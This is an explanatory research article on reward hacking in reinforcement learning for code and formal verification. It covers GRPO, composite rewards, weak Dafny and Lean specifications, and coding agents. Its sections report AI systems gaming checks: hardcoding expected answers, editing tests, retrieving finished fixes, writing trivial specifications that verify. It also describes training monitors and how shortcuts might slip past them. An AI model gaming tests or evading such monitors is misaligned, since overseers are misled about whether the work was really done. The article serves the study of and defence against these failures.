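# Specification gaming under machine-checkable code rewards, and composite rewards as a remedy

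## Why code is trained on checks a machine can run, and what those checks leave out

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what its designer intended. In machine learning, the stated objective is usually a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system to increase it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. When a system learns this kind of behaviour in training by exploiting a flaw in the reward, researchers call it reward hacking.

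Language models that write software learn partly from checks a machine can run. A compiler accepts or rejects a program, and a website either builds or stops with an error message. A training score that a program computes from such checks, without human judgement, is a verifiable reward. It is also a proxy, a quantity that training rewards in place of what people want. People want software that does its job, that the next programmer can read and, if it has a visual interface, that looks decent.

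Such rewards are attractive mostly for a practical reason, which is that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a training method now in wide use, used about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass over the questions requires about nine million scores. No team of people can mark answers at that rate. That project used a separately trained model to score the answers, but for code, a compiler or a test runner can do it. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, add that verifiable rewards are deterministic and easy to interpret, and that unit tests provide a ready supply of them for code. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one.

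### One training step

Suppose a prompt asks a language model for a bakery's website with a menu and an order form. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so every attempt at the same prompt yields a different page. The training system samples a group of, say, eight complete attempts, called rollouts. A program tries to build each page and returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens in the better rollouts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable, and moves on to the next prompt. The eight scores are the only feedback in this step, so the model gets no example of a good page and no explanation of what was wrong with a bad one.

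The method from *DeepSeekMath* is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a chooser of actions). It scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If the G rollouts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes a rollout's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and the advantage's magnitude sets the strength of the update. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this step by step and points out that if one good step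 makes a rollout succeed, training reinforces the filler around it just as strongly. If a page builds, for example, its dull layout gets the same credit as its correct code.

For a pass/fail reward, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of each passing rollout as the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. If six of the eight pages build, each of the six gets +0.58 and each of the two failures gets −1.73. An attractive shop page and a page with one line of text on a white background both get +0.58 if they build.

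If all eight pages build, the mean is 1, and every numerator and the standard deviation are zero. *ExTra* (2026) states the standard convention for this 0/0 case, which sets all the advantages to zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. Some systems skip such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a GRPO variant called DAPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and at least one incorrect answer.

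Making no update when every attempt in a group earns the same reward is sensible for sums with a right answer. Mishra and colleagues even see a natural curriculum in it, since training concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. For the bakery website, however, it ignores quality, the only basis left for comparing pages that all build. Eight such pages may range from barely usable to excellent, and the update is still zero. These groups become more common as the model gets better at building pages.

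### Two failures under one name

A model might learn to edit the test file so that every test passes. This is an exploit, because the check reports success even though the program does not do what the tests were meant to establish. A model might also learn to write bakery pages that build every time but contain only a heading, a paragraph and a bare form. The check correctly reports that these pages build, but they lack a quality that was not rewarded, because the training effort went to the one that was. This second failure is called crowding out, and a rough way to tell it from an exploit is to ask whether the check's result was true.

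The line between neglect and exploitation is not always clear. A blank page also passes a build check, and whether that counts as neglect or as an exploit depends on whether one thinks the check was meant to show that the page has any content.

Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for both cheating the tests and writing poor code. Deshpande and colleagues sort reward hacks in code into 54 kinds, and their list includes modified tests alongside tangled code, excessive comments and other declines in the quality of the solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, instead calls any wrong solution that passes the tests a false positive. Some false positives arise passively, from tests with poor coverage. Others count as reward hacking because the model actively looked for a leak, for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet. This distinction is useful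 for explaining how a wrong program passed, but it leaves out code that is correct as far as it goes and merely poor in quality.

The difference matters because the two failures need different repairs. Locking the test file stops a model from editing its tests, while a score for visual design would not. Fixing dull pages requires a signal that measures dullness, since a tamper-proof build check would not improve them. However, adding that signal can bring back the first failure, because every new signal is another check with its own flaws.

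### A plain page and a rich page

To illustrate crowding out with invented numbers, suppose the model can answer the bakery prompt in two styles. The plain page builds 95% of the time and has a quality of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rich page has a quality of 0.8 but builds only 70% of the time, because it has more components and so more places for an error.

If the reward is 1 for a page that builds, the plain style averages 0.95 and the rich style 0.70, so training moves the model toward plain pages. If the reward is instead the quality score when the page builds and 0 otherwise, the averages become 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 for the plain style and 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 for the rich one, which puts the rich style ahead.

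The same thing happens inside a single GRPO group. Take four plain pages and four rich ones, and let one of the rich pages fail to build:

| Rollouts | Build-only reward | Advantage | Quality, if it builds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four plain pages, all build | 1 | +0.38 | 0.3 | −0.52 |
| Three rich pages that build | 1 | +0.38 | 0.8 | +1.22 |
| One rich page that fails | 0 | −2.65 | 0 | −1.57 |

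Under the build-only reward, the one failure outweighs the three successes, and the advantages of the four rich pages sum to −1.51. Under the quality reward, they sum to +2.09. The broken page still gets a strongly negative advantage, as it should, so training pushes the model toward rich pages that work. If the fourth rich page had also built, the build-only reward would have produced no update, while the quality reward would have given every rich page an advantage of +1 and every plain page −1.

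This calculation counts a failed page as worth zero, not as a loss. On these numbers, the rich style would still earn more if it built only 36 times in 100, and a bakery owner might reasonably disagree with that ranking.

### Three results from theory

Economists have studied this problem in pay schemes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the skills on the exam.

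In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort is burdensome. The employer sees noisy signals of that effort and pays a wage that is a linear function of them. The best bonus for the measured task depends heavily on how the tasks interact. If effort on one task makes effort on the other harder for the worker, the tasks are substitutes and the best bonus shrinks. If it makes the other easier, they are complements and the best bonus grows. The best contract has no bonus at all in one special case, a home contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential to the job but impossible to measure. This result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, but it requires the contractor to be willing to do some careful work without extra pay.

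In GRPO, the close counterpart of a fixed wage is a reward that is the same for every rollout. It produces no update, so the model keeps whatever sense of design it acquired earlier. That could well be better than training it only on whether its code builds. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully too. A composite reward, which combines two or more signals, is meant to do roughly the same. But the argument depends on rewarded and unrewarded goals competing, and in code they don't always. Reliability and richness do compete, because simple pages break less often. Clear structure, however, probably helps a program both pass its tests and stay readable, and in that case rewarding tests alone would also improve readability.

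*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI. It assumes that quality has more dimensions than any evaluation covers, and that a trained model behaves as if it divided a fixed budget of effort among those dimensions, with weights that lean partly toward the evaluation. Under these assumptions, no uncovered dimension gets more effort than is ideal, and some typically get less. Extra signals shorten the list of uncovered dimensions, but the paper assumes, rather than proves, that they can never empty it. Because the comparison is with an ideal allocation, all the neglected qualities could still be better than before training. A covered dimension that is rewarded more than it is worth gets too much effort.

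Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a harsher conclusion from stronger assumptions. They assume that a person values all L attributes of the world, that a shared resource limit forces trade-offs among them, and that the proxy includes only some of them. They prove (in their first theorem) that if optimisation of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimiser can lower it a little and use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

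The second theorem addresses whether the person ends up worse off overall, and gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any given level, the feasible states that are better than that level must form a compact set, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low.

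These theorems still apply with five signals instead of one, as long as a sixth attribute matters. However, they describe the limit of complete optimisation, and real training runs stop before reaching it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender whose proxy covers two of four attributes, true utility rises at first and falls only later. The worst outcome for a bakery page is also fairly mild.

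Their two remedies are more relevant to practice. One is to keep the attributes the proxy omits at their current levels. The other is to revise the proxy repeatedly, each time choosing the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. If the optimiser wastes nothing, improving such a proxy also improves true utility as long as the world stays close to the state for which the proxy was chosen. For composite rewards, this suggests choosing signals that target the current model's errors and changing the signals as those errors change.

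Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Their cleaning robot example shows that leaving something out of the proxy can be harmless. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen each add 1 to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never reverses the true ranking of two policies, although it sometimes gives equal scores to policies that the true reward ranks differently. A proxy that rewards only the attic reverses some rankings, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. By the same definition, the build check and the quality reward in the bakery example are a hackable pair.

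The main theorem says that among all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. The same holds for any set with some volume in the space of policies. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, provided that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this small condition was missing from the original statement. A language model that samples its tokens looks much more like the first case than the finite one.

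Under this theorem, a composite reward is just another reward function. It is unhackable only if it ranks everything as people would, and nobody expects a build check plus a design score to do that. But the definition of hackability is all or nothing, so it cannot express that one proxy is far less dangerous than another. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but only experiments can show how much a second signal reduces the damage.

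### Putting several signals into one reward

*The Verification Horizon* judges a training signal by three criteria. Scalability is whether the signal can be produced cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness is whether its verdicts stay reliable across varied and adversarial outputs as a model is optimised against it. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of the user's intent. A judge model, which is a language or vision-language model that scores outputs in place of a person, is scalable and more faithful, but a model in training can learn to exploit it. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. The Qwen team finds that most existing approaches meet two of the three criteria.

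This is the reason to use composite rewards. A build check or a test suite adds robustness, a judge adds faithfulness, and both are practical to run millions of times. The judge also gives different scores to the eight bakery pages that all build, so the group produces an update again. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, gives similar advice for programs that a model writes from a plain-language description. It recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever possible, and rewarding preferences only if the code runs correctly.

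There are four basic ways to combine the signals. A gate gives no reward unless a condition holds, for example that the page builds. A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. A product multiplies the signals together. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount for a defect. The table applies each method to the two bakery pages. It assigns a quality score of zero to a page that fails to build, since there is nothing to look at.

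| Reward | Plain page | Rich page | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build only | 0.95 | 0.70 | plain |
| Gate: quality, if it builds | 0.285 | 0.56 | rich |
| Weighted sum: half build, half quality | 0.62 | 0.63 | rich, barely |
| Weighted sum: 0.6 build, 0.4 quality | 0.68 | 0.64 | plain |
| Product: build × quality | 0.285 | 0.56 | rich |
| Penalty: quality, minus 0.5 if the build fails | 0.26 | 0.41 | rich |
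| Penalty: quality, minus 2 if the build fails | 0.185 | −0.04 | plain |

When the check is pass/fail, gating the quality score on it gives the same reward as multiplying the two. The rewards can differ when the check gives partial credit. A program that passes half its tests and has a quality score of 0.8 gets 0.4 if the scores are multiplied, but 0 if the gate requires every test to pass.

Somebody has to choose the weights in the sum and the size of the penalty. Here the sum favours the rich page only if quality carries more than about 0.48 of the weight, and the penalty does so only if it stays below 1.1. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) also shows that training on a sum may drift toward whichever reward is easier to get.

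A reward that sums separate checks gives credit to code that builds, even if the code passes none of the other checks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a reward with this kind of partial credit for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Code that built but did not pass the proof checker still received some reward, and the model drifted toward templates that build.

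Partial credit can still help a weak model. If none of the eight rollouts passes a gate, all eight rewards are zero, and so are the advantages, so the model learns nothing from the attempt. A gate therefore suits a model that already meets the condition fairly often.

None of the four forms fixes a bad signal. Suppose the model learns a trick during training, perhaps putting a flattering description in the page's own text, that raises the judge's score for the plain page from 0.3 to 0.6 without improving the page. The gated reward then averages 0.57 for the plain style and 0.56 for the rich one, so the model goes back to writing plain pages.

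## Formal statements that compile but say too little

A build check establishes little about a website, and a similar check can establish even less in formal mathematics and program verification. People in these fields write theorems or software requirements in a language precise enough for a computer to process. The computer can confirm that a statement is well formed and that a proof is valid, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

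### What the checker accepts

Lean is a language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. A formal statement in Lean gives a theorem's objects, assumptions and conclusion, but not its proof. Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language. When only the statement matters, the translator writes `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean then accepts any well-formed statement, true or false. For example, it accepts `theorem t : 1 + 1 = 3 := sorry` with only a warning.

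In Dafny, the programmer writes a specification next to the code. Preconditions, marked `requires`, state which inputs are allowed, and postconditions, marked `ensures`, state what must be true of the output. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the postconditions for every allowed input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone thought of. But the proof is only as good as the specification. Here is a function that should sort a list of whole numbers:

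```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures |b| == |a|
{
  b := a;
}
```

The only postcondition is that the output `b` has the same length as the input `a`. The function returns its input unchanged, so it verifies. Requiring the output to be in order as well would not be enough, because a function that returned a list of zeros would pass. A full specification also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input:

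```
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

*DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two programs that verify against it return different outputs for the same valid input. For the input [3, 1, 2], a sorting specification that constrains only the output's length allows both [3, 1, 2] and [0, 0, 0], while the full specification allows only [1, 2, 3]. Some tasks have several right answers, so a specification can be weak in this sense and still be correct. The extreme cases are `ensures true`, which every program satisfies, and `requires false`, which allows no inputs and so leaves nothing to prove.

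A model trained to write code for a fixed specification can exploit gaps that the specification's author left. If the model instead writes the specification for a fixed program, it can leave the gaps itself, and the reward encourages this because the length clause is much easier to prove than the other two.

### Rewarding compilation alone

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models to translate mathematics problems into Lean statements. The reward was 1 if the statement compiled and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, found it equivalent to the original problem, and 0 otherwise. The training data were 859 problems in ordinary language, 488 from school and competition mathematics and 371 from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Training used no reference translations.

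The team also trained a model on the compile check alone. On ProofNet, 100% of its statements compiled and 0% matched the problem. It had learned to produce the same irrelevant statement every time. One problem asks for a proof that a holomorphic function (a complex function with a derivative) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model's translation was:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
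```

The theorem's name sounds roughly right, but its statement is just `False`, Lean's standard proposition that has no proof. GRPO helps explain why the model kept producing statements like this. Once every rollout for a prompt compiles, all the advantages are zero. FormaRL also omits the usual penalty for the model drifting from a reference copy of itself, so nothing pulled it back.

Training on the judge alone failed in the opposite way. The model copied ordinary language from the problem into its answers. The judge approved 74.7% of them, but only 0.27% compiled and none passed both checks.

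FormaRL, which includes both checks in the reward, raised the share of ProofNet translations that passed both from 4.0% to 26.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,200 example translations raised it to 18.9%. Translations from the two trained versions compiled about equally often (35.6% and 35.9%), so FormaRL's advantage came from preserving meaning more often. On 1,000 textbook problems outside the training set, the scores were much lower, at 9.6% with FormaRL and 7.5% with fine-tuning.

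### Rewarding proof without strength

A verifier is stricter than a compiler because it also checks that the program satisfies its specification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model writes that specification for a finished Dafny program. They built a set of 20,000 programs, mostly translated from Python, with reference specifications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, first to imitate about 3,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning on another 4,500.

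One version of the reward gives credit to specifications that compile and verify. Another adds a "subset reward" for strength, which requires Dafny to prove that the model's precondition allows every input the reference allows, and that on those inputs the model's postcondition implies the reference's. A sorting specification that only requires the output to have the same length as the input would fail this test, because equal length does not imply correct order. The table gives results on 512 held-out programs.

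| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Imitation only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B | Then compile and verify rewards | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | Then compile, verify and strength rewards | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B | Imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | Then compile and verify rewards | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B | Then compile, verify and strength rewards | 85.9% | 55.3% |

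Without the strength reward, the smallest model's verification rate nearly tripled, but the strength of its specifications barely changed. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of specifications that verified but were not provably as strong as the reference. Without the strength reward, this share rose from 15.6% to 72.1% for the 0.5B model and from 28.7% to 55.3% for the 14B model. With the reward, it ended at 35.7% for the 0.5B model and 30.6% for the 14B model.

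Yan and colleagues call the verification-only result reward hacking, and report that specification strength kept falling during that training as the model dropped clauses it could not get through the verifier. However, final strength was slightly above the imitation baseline at all five model sizes, so training on verification alone did not leave the models worse at writing strong specifications than they were before reinforcement learning. Instead, nearly all of the training went toward passing the verifier, which crowded out improvement in strength.

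Some of the trivial specifications look more like cheating. One program came with a list of postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"` and `500 <= 5000`. Dafny verifies these because they are true, but they don't constrain what the program does. In a more typical case, a program searches a grid for a princess, marked "p". The verification-only model's specification guaranteed little more than that the returned coordinates lie between −1 and the edge of the grid. The specification from the model with the strength reward guaranteed that the returned cell contains a "p" or, if both coordinates are −1, that the grid has none. The reference specification did not cover grids without a princess.

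The best 14B model verified 14.0% of 300 harder programs, each combining several functions, compared with 8.3% after imitation alone. Only 7.7% of its specifications were as strong as the reference, up from 4.7%.

### The same failure in 2026

The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks with fixed specifications and gave no reward to answers that changed them. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But the specification for one task, a puzzle about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned 0. Other specifications contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

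This diagnosis rests on five logged prompts, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from such shortcuts. As a remedy, Claude Opus 4.5 rated every task in a wider pool for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks were kept. A new run on those tasks peaked at a held-out reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097. That drop is hard to interpret because the filter also removed easy tasks. *ExVerus* (2026) reports a similar problem in a synthetic dataset for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. Many tasks had preconditions or postconditions that made them trivial to verify, and a majority vote over five judge-model ratings left 67 usable tasks.

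Weak specifications are also common when no reward favors them. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files that language models had written for Verus, each with a program, a specification and a proof. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% also passed a test for empty specifications, a set of example inputs and outputs, and a comparison with a reference specification. Some of the rest may be fine, because a failed attempt to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ. If this is typical, models already write weak specifications before reinforcement learning on verification, and the training need only make them more frequent.

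### Whether the second signal closes the gap

The added signals clearly remove the crudest failures. What remains depends on whatever now checks the meaning, and that differs between the projects.

Re:Form compares the model's specification with a reference specification and gives no further reward once the model has matched it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weak reference, for a function that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference guarantees that a match exists if the function reports one, but it guarantees nothing when the function reports none. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added that a match in first position must be reported. The resulting specification earned full reward because it was stronger than the reference, but it still allowed the function to miss a match in second position. References can also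 be wrong. *VerusEval* identified 61 suspicious reference specifications and found likely defects in 36 of them.

SpecRL tests a specification against wrong outputs instead of the reference. It runs the program, changes the output, and rewards the specification for each false output it rejects. The reward has four parts, each available only if the previous step succeeds: 0.05 for a readable answer, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 for the share of false outputs rejected. On that scale, `ensures true` would earn about 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.2, so SpecRL sets the reward for trivial specifications to zero.

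In the list example, the reference specification rejected 2 of 8 false outputs, the Re:Form-style one rejected 5, and SpecRL's rejected all 8. The average gain on the main benchmark was smaller, with the 7B model's rejection rate rising from 18.2% to 24.3%. An experiment with a 1.5B model showed that the verification step was still necessary. Without it, the model's specifications rejected more false outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer of those specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. SpecRL also treats the program's own behaviour as correct, so if the program has a bug, the ideal specification would describe the bug.

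FormaRL relies on a judge model, so the judge's error rate matters. When Huang and colleagues had a language model introduce errors into correct ProofNet statements, DeepSeek-V3 caught 93.5% of them. That is good for a single verdict, but training samples four rollouts per problem. If all four compile but are wrong, and the judge's errors are independent, it rejects all four only 76% of the time (0.935⁴). In most of the other cases, it accepts exactly one wrong statement, which gets the reward and an advantage of +1.73.

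Human reviewers accepted 38.8% of the FormaRL model's compiled statements, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge used in the evaluation, accepted 50.4%. For an earlier translation model, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge was too generous to both models by about 12 points, and the FormaRL paper concludes that there is no evidence of reward hacking. This comparison does not test DeepSeek-V3, the larger judge used in training, but another result does. On the textbook problems, a FormaRL model led the earlier one by 2.4 points when Qwen was the judge and by only 0.3 when DeepSeek-V3 was. If the model had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's errors, its lead should have been larger under DeepSeek-V3. The same figures suggest that the gain on unfamiliar problems is very small, although on ProofNet the lead under DeepSeek-V3 was still 9 points.

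The training run was also short. With three passes over 859 problems and four rollouts each, the model made about 10,300 attempts, which gave it few chances to discover what the judge overlooks. Longer training against a judge can produce worse results, as later cases with websites and games show.

Even when a model isn't exploiting the reward, it can write formal statements that look right but have no content. The *FormaRL* paper prints one translation of the holomorphic function problem from the model trained with both checks. The problem assumes that the function's imaginary part is constant, but the translation assumes only that equal values of the function have equal imaginary parts, which is true of any function. The translation also assumes that every set of complex numbers is open. That is false, and anything follows from a false assumption, so the theorem would be true whatever its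 conclusion and is useless as a translation.

A better judge should help. When the team used the weaker Qwen model as the training judge instead of DeepSeek-V3, more statements compiled, but the evaluator accepted only 41% of those that did, compared with 52% with DeepSeek-V3. *CriticLean* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a specialised judge for Lean statements.

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the most heavily checked project so far, pairs each Lean specification with a version that a computer can run on test cases. An answer has to compile, give the right verdict on correct and incorrect outputs, and satisfy several judge models. After training, a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded within four attempts on 84.3% of problems, up from 14.3%, although the evaluation used the same kinds of checks as the training. Experts reviewed 300 of the benchmark's specifications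 and programs, which larger models had written and which had already passed the tests and judges. They found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. In nine of the 300, both versions of the specification contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so a proof that the two agreed could not reveal it.

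## Coding agents that pass the tests by shortcuts

A coding agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code, and looking at the results before choosing the next step. Training usually scores only the final code, by running tests on it. The models in the previous section could exploit only gaps in a specification, but an agent can also fit its code to the tests it can see, alter the tests, or find someone else's finished solution.

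### How a test suite becomes a reward

In the typical training task, repository repair, the agent gets a software project with a bug and a description of the problem, and has to fix the code. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team makes such tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers submit changes to a project as "pull requests". A program takes a pull request that fixed a reported problem and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the project to its state before the fix and packs it into an isolated environment, with a script that runs the tests after each attempt. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

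The pipeline checks the script by running it on the project without the fix, where it must fail, and with the fix, where it must pass. This check shows that the tests can distinguish the original fix from no fix, but not whether they can distinguish a good solution from a bad one when both differ from the original.

Tests can produce false negatives (correct solutions that fail) as well as false positives (wrong solutions that pass). Both errors give GRPO a wrong training signal. Suppose only one of eight attempts is correct, but it fails the tests and one of the wrong attempts passes. The passing attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the correct one gets −0.38, the same as the other failures.

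The Qwen team found real tasks whose tests could reject correct code or accept incorrect code. One task's instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required operators that the instruction never mentioned, so a correct loop would fail. Another task's expected output contained a typo, and working code failed for not reproducing it. A third task involved a package that would not load without an optional library, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations, so an attempt could pass without fixing the bug.

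To remove such tasks, the team built an agent to judge them. It explores the repository, runs commands, reads the tests, and decides whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The team compared its decisions with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. A version that also saw worked examples and the original fix scored 91 on judging clarity and 81 on judging whether the tests matched the instruction.

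Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so some tasks that look too hard are actually broken. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-Bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and about the same results on SWE-Bench Verified. All three benchmarks use tests to score repairs to code from real projects.

Agents also cheat more often when the tests are faulty. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder where the agent could read and edit most of the tests. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On those nine, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) wrote expected answers directly into its code four times, Anthropic's Claude Code (Sonnet 4) three times and Google's Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) twice. On the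 other 145 problems, the counts were one, three and zero.

One of the nine tasks asks for a pair of numbers and has many correct answers, but its tests accept only one arbitrary pair, which an agent is unlikely to produce without copying it. The benchmark involved no training, but a task like this could reward almost nothing except copying if it were used in training. Filtering out such tasks therefore removes a source of reward hacking as well as some noise.

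### Which shortcuts lead to a pass

Even tests that match the task check only the final code, not how the agent arrived at it. The Qwen team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories, since these might contain the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. It then automatically reviewed its agent's logs on the training tasks for behaviour that could produce a pass without honest debugging. The table gives the share of attempts with each behaviour and how often those attempts passed.

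| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Choosing edits by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Looking elsewhere for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
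| Retrieving the finished fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that retrieved the finished fix had a pass rate 12 percentage points above average, and attempts that looked for information about the fix had a pass rate slightly above average. Every other shortcut was associated with a lower pass rate. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions had made the other shortcuts less effective, and that the remaining problem was agents actively searching for the answer.

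The table is weak evidence for that, though it may be right. An agent might alter the tests mainly when a task is too hard for it, and then the pass rate would be low even if altering the tests helped. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but the table pools all tasks, so it doesn't show whether an attempt with altered tests beats the others at its task. The correlations are also small, between −0.11 and +0.05.

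### The Qwen team's penalty

For its main experiment, the Qwen team added a monitor to the training of Qwen-Turbo. The monitor searched the full log of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, for known shortcuts such as opening a page that contains the original fix. If it found one, training penalised the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examined a sample of attempts, favouring those that had passed or set off the monitor, and the team added recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

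The team then used the three SWE-Bench variants to test models trained with and without the penalty. An attempt counts as a clean success if it passes the tests and the monitor does not flag it. Each cell in the table gives the result for training without the penalty, then with it. The last column is the ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the other two columns.

| Benchmark | Clean successes | Flagged successes | All successes |
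|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

During training without the penalty, the ordinary pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the successes came from flagged attempts. Late in the run the clean rate dropped sharply, which the test results alone would not have shown.

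The improvement is hard to interpret because the monitor that shaped the reward also determines which successes count as clean. A model trained to avoid being flagged by the monitor will therefore score well on this measure. The ordinary pass rate, which does not depend on the monitor, fell by almost eight points.

Still, if the penalty had only removed the flagged successes, the pass rate would have fallen by 28 points. Instead, unflagged successes replaced most of them. The model may have started to fix bugs whose solutions it used to look up, or it may have found shortcuts that the monitor did not detect. Some of the flagged attempts may also have been harmless, because the agent opened a suspicious page but would have solved the task anyway. Once the model stopped opening such pages, those attempts would no longer be flagged.

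The model trained without the penalty passed about 65% of its unflagged attempts, and the model trained with it passed about 61%. The penalty therefore did not improve the pass rate on unflagged attempts, but it raised their share of all attempts from 62% to 99%. These results fit a model that could already fix many of these bugs and stopped looking up the answers, but they also fit a model whose shortcuts went undetected. Human review of a sample of clean successes would help to distinguish these explanations, as would rerunning both models without network access.

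### A penalty with a more independent measure

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming contest problems and subtracted from the reward a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it writes. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each passing solution was honest, and hidden tests that played no part in the reward to check whether it was correct.

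Without the penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions involved cheating, compared with 1–5% under a strong penalty. The judge, GPT-5.4, is not fully independent of the probe because it also labelled the probe's training examples. The hidden tests are better evidence. Solutions that passed them without cheating rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–19%, so the model did solve more problems.

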